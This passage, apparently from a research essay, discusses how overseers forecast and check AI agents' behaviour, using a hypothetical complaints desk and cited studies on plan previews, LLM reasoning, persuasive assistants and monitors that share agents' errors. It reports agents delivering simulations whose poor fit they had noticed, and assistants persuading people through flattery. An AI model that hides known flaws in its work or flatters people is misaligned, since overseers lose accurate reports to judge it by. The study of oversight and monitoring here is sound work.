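Nadj and colleagues worry that planners who rely on such a tool will be unable to take over when its model is wrong. The experiment didn't test this, because the tool never failed. Students may also have had no reason to remember a number they could read off the chart. Still, when students used the feature, those who answered more questions correctly tended to make plans with fewer errors (r = −0.42), so understanding the plan seems to have remained useful.

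Other experiments have had mixed results on whether what-if tools help. Nadj and colleagues cite two in which the tools improved decisions, two in which they made no significant difference, and one in which people did better without them. Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, found that a what-if tool improved production scheduling for about half their participants and made it worse for the rest. A tool with no effect would produce roughly the same pattern, since chance alone would raise some scores and lower others. Yet all but one participant thought the tool had helped, and people kept this belief even after seeing results that contradicted it. A firm therefore shouldn't judge a simulation by asking the person who oversees the AI whether it is useful.

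A what-if tool evaluates only the options people think of. The complaints overseer might try refund limits of $90, $100 and $110, find that $100 works best, and never consider having the agents ask for a photograph of the damage.

A model can also leave out an effect that its user has overlooked. If it includes refund spending but not the customers who stop buying, every cut in the refund limit will look like an improvement, and an overseer who tries more options will only move closer to a limit of zero. Before relying on the model, the firm should run it with last year's settings and check whether it reproduces that year's sales as well as its refunds.

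### Previewing what an AI agent will do

Many AI agents can show a plan before they act, and an overseer can treat this plan as a forecast. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use such plans. In a simulated environment, an agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The 248 participants were in four groups. One could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions as it worked, one could do both, and one could do neither.

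Three of the six plans were flawed, but most people trusted them. Depending on the task and group, only 3% to 27% of people had an appropriate level of trust in a flawed plan, compared with 75% to 97% for a good one. Letting people edit the plans did not make them better at judging which to trust. Editing raised the quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered that of the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

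A perfect plan also didn't reliably predict the result. The agent failed about a third of the tasks for which it had a perfect plan, nearly always because it got a detail wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. In one travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people in the groups that let the agent act alone got the right result. In the groups that could correct individual actions, 22% to 23% did, so most people missed the mistake even when they could have fixed it.

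Agents have improved greatly since then, so these failure rates are out of date. The gap between a plan and its execution still matters, because some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged an agent's work by its plan.

Showing people the consequences of a plan may work better than showing its steps. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in a plan and accepted or rejected it, and some then saw what carrying it out would do. The complaints firm could copy this procedure by asking its overseer for a verdict on a plan before and after seeing the consequences, and counting how often the second verdict was better.

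The firm has to run something to find out the consequences. The table compares five ways to look ahead. The comparison is based on reasoning about the complaints desk, not on experiments.

| Method | What the firm runs | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Nothing beyond the plan itself | The agent will follow the plan, and the plan will work. |
| Trial run in a copy of the system | The agent and copies of its tools | The copied records match the live ones. |
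| Simulated customers | The agent and a program that answers its letters | The program reacts as customers do. |
| Replay of past cases | The agent on real letters | Future complaints will resemble past ones. |
| Projection of totals | A few lines of arithmetic | The agents' average behaviour will stay the same. |

A trial run can show that an agent would send a customer the wrong form, before any customer receives it. But one run is weak evidence, because runs with the same setup can turn out very differently, as they did in the supply-chain experiments.

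Simulated customers can show what happens after an agent's first reply, which a replay of old letters can't, but they can be too agreeable. Suppose 20% of simulated customers complain again after a refusal, but 45% of real customers do. With 1,000 refusals a month, the simulation would predict 200 repeat complaints and the firm would receive 450. The firm should compare the simulated and real rates before it uses the simulation to choose a policy.

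### When a rough model is enough

AI agents are hard to predict mainly because an accurate model of one is hard to build and soon goes out of date. Warner describes a display for people who supervise an automatic controller, in which the model has to include the controller as well as the vehicle. Engineers in the 1960s could copy the controller's equations into the model, but nobody has equations for how the complaints agents will treat a customer.

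The closest available model of an agent is a copy of it, but the copy stops matching the live agent when the developer updates the live model or the agent adds to its notes. An adaptive agent may also respond to the overseer's decision over several weeks, in ways that a trial lasting an afternoon would not show.

A rough model of the process around the agent may be enough for many decisions. The backlog projection treats all the agents as a single rate of 30 cases a day and ignores how they reason. Experiments with physical systems give this approach some support. According to Warner, Bernotat found that even inaccurate predictions led to better control than no prediction. Kelley found the same, but noted that a less accurate model was useful over a shorter period and took people longer to learn to use.

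Some inaccuracies in a predictive model are worse than others. Warner cites a study of automatic aircraft landing in which a model that responded faster than the real system caused overshoots. Similarly, if the firm's model assumes that new reviewers can start immediately, the overseer will ask for them too late, and the backlog will rise above the level the overseer meant to maintain.

Warner also notes that people can often tolerate an inaccurate model if it is updated often. Suppose a new version of the agents starts sending 45 cases a day. A 20-day projection that still assumes 30 would be 300 cases too low, but one based on the average of the last five days would reflect the new rate after five days. The forecast error would also show the overseer that something had changed. In the earlier example, the backlog would reach 300 on day 5 instead of 225, far outside the expected range.

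This reply is limited because Warner's examples mostly involve vehicles, whose behaviour follows stable physical laws, whereas a software update can change an agent overnight. The backlog model predicts how many customers will wait, but not how many the agents will treat unfairly. Past averages also can't show how the agents will respond to a new instruction.

To predict the effect of a new instruction, the firm can combine trial runs with the rough model. Suppose it wants the agents to verify every claim, and repeated trials suggest that they would then send the reviewers 40 cases a day instead of 30. With the two new reviewers starting on day 6, the projected backlog on day 20 is now 350 cases instead of 150. Before changing the instruction, the overseer can see that two new reviewers won't be enough.

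## Language models as aids to dynamic judgment

The complaints overseer could ask a language model to build a projection like that and identify what it leaves out, or just ask the model what to do about the refund limit. This will help only if the model reasons correctly about delays and accumulation, the firm can rely on the model's simulations, and the advice improves the overseer's decisions.

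### How well the models reason

Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, gave three models the midterm and final exams from a graduate course on stocks, flows and feedback at Boğaziçi University. Each model received the exam paper and a one-line instruction. The course instructor graded the models' answers, and the researchers compared the marks with those of the 28 students. The table shows marks out of 100 for both exams and for five of the ten questions.

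| Question | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers about key concepts | 100 | 100 | 90 | 74 |
| Drawing a stock from its flows, and the reverse | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Working out how a system could behave | 75 | 100 | 45 | 68 |
| Delays and the behaviour they produce | 70 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Finding faults in equations | 87 | 93 | 87 | 34 |
| Whole midterm | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
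| Whole final | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |

ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the class average on both exams. All three models were far better than the students at criticising equations but worse at drawing how a stock changes. The drawing task is close to the one that causes stock-flow failure in people, but these students did well on it, presumably because the course had taught them how.

The models got low marks for drawing partly because they tended to describe the curve in words instead of drawing it. Most of the descriptions were reasonable, and an overseer who wants to know whether a backlog is still growing doesn't need a drawing. But each model was tested only once on each exam, too few times to show reliable differences, and newer models have appeared since.

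Models also do well at some decisions that involve no stocks or delays. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players had to discover which of four decks of cards paid best in the long run, and all five models beat the people. In another, players bet on where a coin was hidden, knowing the odds. People bet more when the odds were better, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of what they had whatever the odds. This strategy earned the highest scores, but it might be too risky for a firm that can't afford a bad month.

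Models do worse on the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock once, before it knows how much it will sell. Suppose the shop buys an item for $3 and sells it for $12, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A missed sale costs $9 and a leftover costs $3, so the shop should order about 75. People typically order too few of a profitable item like this one and too many of an unprofitable one. They also chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when one day's sales don't predict the next day's.

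Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found the same errors in GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. GPT-4 strayed up to 70% further from the best order than people did, and the models adjusted their orders toward recent demand more than people did. GPT-4o came close to the best orders. The models made these errors even when given the correct formula. The researchers attribute the errors to the models' architecture and suggest that more sophisticated models overthink, but three models are too few to establish either claim.

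Newer models still have related problems. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,320 simulated stock-ordering problems. A score of 1 meant meeting all demand with nothing left over. Gemini alone averaged 0.49, a standard ordering formula averaged 0.45, and Gemini given the formula's recommendation averaged 0.54.

The formula did better when demand varied randomly around a steady average (0.80 against 0.65), because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend. The model alone also lagged when every delivery took four periods, and Baek and colleagues note that it can lose track of goods on order, as agents playing the beer game did. It also adjusted poorly to costs. When the cost of a missed sale rose from 1 to 19 times the cost of storing a leftover item for one period, the share of periods in which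 Gemini had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%. With the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

But the model did much better when some deliveries never arrived (0.35 against 0.15), because it could work out that an order was lost, while the formula kept counting it as on its way. This suggests that the complaints firm should use a few lines of code to add up the cases under way, and the language model to look for anything the code doesn't track, such as a product recall.

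### Simulations that language models write

A language model could also turn the overseer's description of the complaints process into a simulation. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports how seven Gemini and Claude models did on automated tests of this skill. Some tests use nonsense words as variable names, so a model has to follow the description rather than rely on what it already knows.

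| Task | Number of tests | Share passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn simple sentences into a stock-and-flow model | 9 | 78% to 89% |
| Add links to a model without damaging it | 9 | 44% to 89% |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential | 3 | 33% to 67% |
| Follow instructions about size, variables and loops | 18 | 33% to 67% |
| Repair errors in a model | 7 | 0% to 43% |
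| Explain the errors in a model | 7 | 71% to 100% |

The last two rows are the most useful to a firm. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all seven tests that asked it to explain errors but none of the tests that asked for a repair. The two tasks used different software around the language model, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a firm that already has a simulation would probably gain more by asking a language model to criticise it than to rewrite it.

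One typical fault is adding things the description doesn't mention. In Leitch (2026), *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, the best model passed 89% of 53 tests of drawing cause-and-effect diagrams. When a test limited the diagram's size, though, models run on their developers' servers invented extra links 33% of the time, and models run on a local computer did so 49% of the time. Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, also found that the older GPT-4o listed too many variables. It mistook one standard pattern of feedback for a similar one until the researchers gave it definitions.

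A simulation can also look right and give wrong numbers. In *LunaSim Copilot*, by Park, Vedula and colleagues, four models wrote simulations of five systems, mostly from physics, and the researchers scored the simulations against a rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 94.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%. The rubric gave marks for structure, names and layout as well as equations. Claude 3.7 scored 77% for its simulation of a thrown object, although an error in the air resistance equation made the object's path wrong. The complaints overseer would have the same problem with a neat diagram that wrongly shows a lower refund limit making customers more loyal.

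Newer AI agents can run a simulation, compare its output with data, and revise it. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) tested 16 language models on this job for five physical systems. Two of the models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the first four tasks every time. Almost half of the models never matched the data as closely as the measurement noise allowed.

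One simulation of a battery-powered motor fitted the data almost perfectly, including five experiments that no agent had seen, but its motor delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy from 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy, which is impossible. The agent had fitted one physical constant as two separate ones, and other wrong values hid the mistake. Adding up the energy revealed it at once, whereas more data of the same kind would not have. A simulation of the complaints desk could likewise reproduce last year's ratings while settling more cases than customers had sent. The firm should run the same conservation check on the simulation as on its review cases.

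Most failures were easier to catch. In the four tasks with simulated systems, 48 runs followed the building rules but failed the behaviour test, and in 40 of these the simulation already fitted its own data too poorly. The agents had the figures to see this, and about half of their reports mentioned the mismatch, but they delivered the simulations anyway. When the researchers stated in advance how close the fit had to be, the agents checked it and more of their work passed. The complaints firm could do the same by asking for a simulation that reproduces last year's weekly backlog to within, say, 20 cases.

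### People who decide with a model's advice

Baek and colleagues also tested people in a classroom experiment, where 69 participants ordered stock for up to three simulated products, with a different kind of help for each. The table adds the scores of the formula and the language model without a person.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| The language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
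| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw the model's advice and made the decision themselves did better than people with only the formula (p < 0.001), and better than the model alone. They often departed from the model's advice after demand jumped. They also ordered more when deliveries had gone missing, which the model didn't always detect.

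The complaints overseer's job is closer to the third row, in which the model decided and the person gave occasional guidance. That arrangement did no better than the model on its own. The people in it could see the same mistakes but could only write general advice, which the model might not apply. A firm may therefore gain more by having the overseer decide a few important matters, such as the refund limit, than by asking for comments on everything.

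Every participant had at least the formula's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how much a language model helps someone who would otherwise work unaided. Participants saw demand after every period, which let them judge the advice quickly. Adding a person brought no clear benefit for the product on which the model did best by itself. Nobody measured whether participants had learned anything they could use without the model.

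### Why delay protects a poor adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how quickly people recognise a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth showed how much people still relied on it.

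When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. People began with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four kept its influence when they saw no such evidence.

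The researchers did not test delayed feedback, but it should fall between the two conditions. Suppose the complaints overseer takes one piece of advice a week, all of it bad, and stops trusting the advice after seeing three failures. If results appear within the week, the overseer acts on three pieces of bad advice. If they take six weeks, the third failure appears in week 9, after the overseer has acted on at least eight.

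Real assistants are rarely wrong every time, which makes the problem worse. By the formula Şenol used for falling accuracy, it takes about 29 results to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 80%. At one decision a week, that takes nearly seven months, plus the six-week delay. The complaints firm can learn much faster by asking the assistant about past decisions whose results it already knows, provided the assistant can't look up what happened.

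Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an assistant persuaded people far more than a short statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. While the overseer has no results to judge by, a brief written recommendation is probably safer than a friendly discussion.

### An assistant that asks questions

Instead of recommending a refund limit, the assistant could ask the overseer questions before each change:

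- How many cases are already waiting, and how many more will arrive before the change takes effect?
- When will the result of the last change show up in the figures?
- Who could be harmed without appearing on the screen?

*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) uses Dörner's research to argue for AI that counteracts people's usual errors. According to Grisogono, people can easily tell a list of successful microworld behaviours from a list of unsuccessful ones, yet about 90% behave in the unsuccessful ways once in charge. If so, overseers need reminders while they are making decisions more than they need lessons beforehand.

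Language models are better at explaining errors in a simulation than at repairing them, which is another reason to have them ask the overseer questions. This also requires less trust in the model, because a pointless question wastes a minute, while a wrong answer can lead to weeks of bad refunds before anyone notices. The overseer may also have information the assistant lacks, such as that a manufacturer is about to recall a toaster.

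But asking overseers questions helps only if they can answer them. Many of the MIT students could not work out when a store was fullest, and asking them about stocks would not have given them the answer. An overseer who hears the same three questions every morning may soon answer them without thinking, or may wrongly assume that nothing else matters once they are answered. In the ordering experiment, the people who received an answer with reasons got the best results.

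An assistant that gives advice less often might keep the overseer's attention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions without learning whether they were right. Some had an assistant that always gave advice, and others had one that withheld it on some decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective assistant's advice, while everyone else tended to accept less. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice and kept the quality of advice the same, so the self-described experts were responding to the withholding itself. A confident overseer might therefore listen more to a selective assistant even if it withholds advice arbitrarily.

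The complaints firm would probably do best with a mixture of ordinary software and the assistant. The software would show the backlog and the date when the last change should take effect, so nobody has to work them out. The assistant would ask about things the software can't count, and only when the overseer is about to change something. If asked, it would give a recommendation after the overseer had written down a first decision. None of these studies tested such an assistant, so this is a proposal to try out.

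### When the assistant and the agents make the same mistake

The assistant may miss exactly the errors the overseer needs to catch. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 100 customers a month, and an assistant that checks their work catches 80% of ordinary mistakes. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agents', 20 wrongful refusals get through. But if the agents refuse people because they misread the rule about gifts, and the assistant misreads it in the same way, it might catch only 30%, and 70 would get through. The overseer would feel more confident in those 70 refusals because two AI systems agreed on them.

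Using a model from another developer may not be enough to prevent this. Frochte and Schmidt found that agents built on different model families repeatedly arrived at the same wrong values. In two cases, the researchers traced these values to how the agents filled gaps between measurements. The agents had made the same reasonable-looking assumption about the data, so changing the model would not have helped. The study was about building simulations and did not measure how often an assistant misses a supervised agent's mistakes.

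An assistant can also adopt someone else's error if it reads their answer first. In the ordering experiment, the formula counted lost deliveries as still on their way, and the language model sometimes followed the formula's recommendation instead of noticing the loss. The complaints assistant should therefore judge a case from the customer's letter and the order record before it sees what the agent decided. The firm should test the assistant on mistakes its agents have made, because it may catch invented ones much more easily.

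### A trial to settle the matter

A trial could use a simulated complaints desk that runs for 52 weeks, with one decision a week. Participants would set the refund limit, hire reviewers and change the agents' instructions. A low limit would drive customers away, new reviewers would take three weeks to start, and the agents' behaviour would change without notice in week 26. Because the researchers would know all the equations, they could calculate the best policy.

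They would assign people at random to one of four groups:

1. An ordinary screen with the daily figures.
2. The same screen with a projection of the backlog, produced by ordinary software.
3. The screen and projection, with an assistant that recommends a decision and gives reasons.
4. The screen and projection, with an assistant that only asks questions.

The second group is essential because without it, a benefit that a simple projection could provide might be attributed to an assistant. Within each group, half the participants would see the effect on customers after one week and half after six. In six of the weeks, chosen in advance, both assistants would fail to account for the previous change, whose effects had not yet appeared. The assistant that gives answers would recommend changing the limit again, and the one that asks questions would ask only about the wording of the agents' letters.

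The researchers would mainly measure how much more each person's decisions cost than the best policy. They would also record how often people reversed a change to the refund limit, how accurately they predicted its effect, how soon they noticed the change in week 26, and how often they followed the assistant's advice in the six bad weeks. Everyone would then play a shorter game without an assistant, to show whether they had learned anything or had only followed advice.

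The trial would need about 126 people in each of the eight combinations, or roughly 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the longer delay changes an assistant's benefit by half a standard deviation. Few firms have that many overseers, so researchers could use online volunteers for the full trial and then compare the two assistants, with the six-week delay, among about 130 people who supervise AI agents for a living.

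If the third group did best with quick results but lost its lead with slow ones, a likely reason would be that people trusted bad advice. The six bad weeks would show whether they had followed it more often. If the fourth group kept its lead in the final game, people would have learned something from the questions. If the second group did as well as the third and fourth groups, the firm would not need a language model for this job.

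Researchers could measure shared errors without recruiting participants. They would collect several hundred real mistakes by the agents, mix them with correct decisions, and have several assistants judge the full set. One assistant would use the same model as the agents, and the others would use different models. Each would judge the decisions both with and without access to the agents' reasoning. Counting the mistakes that every assistant missed would show how much protection a second model gives.
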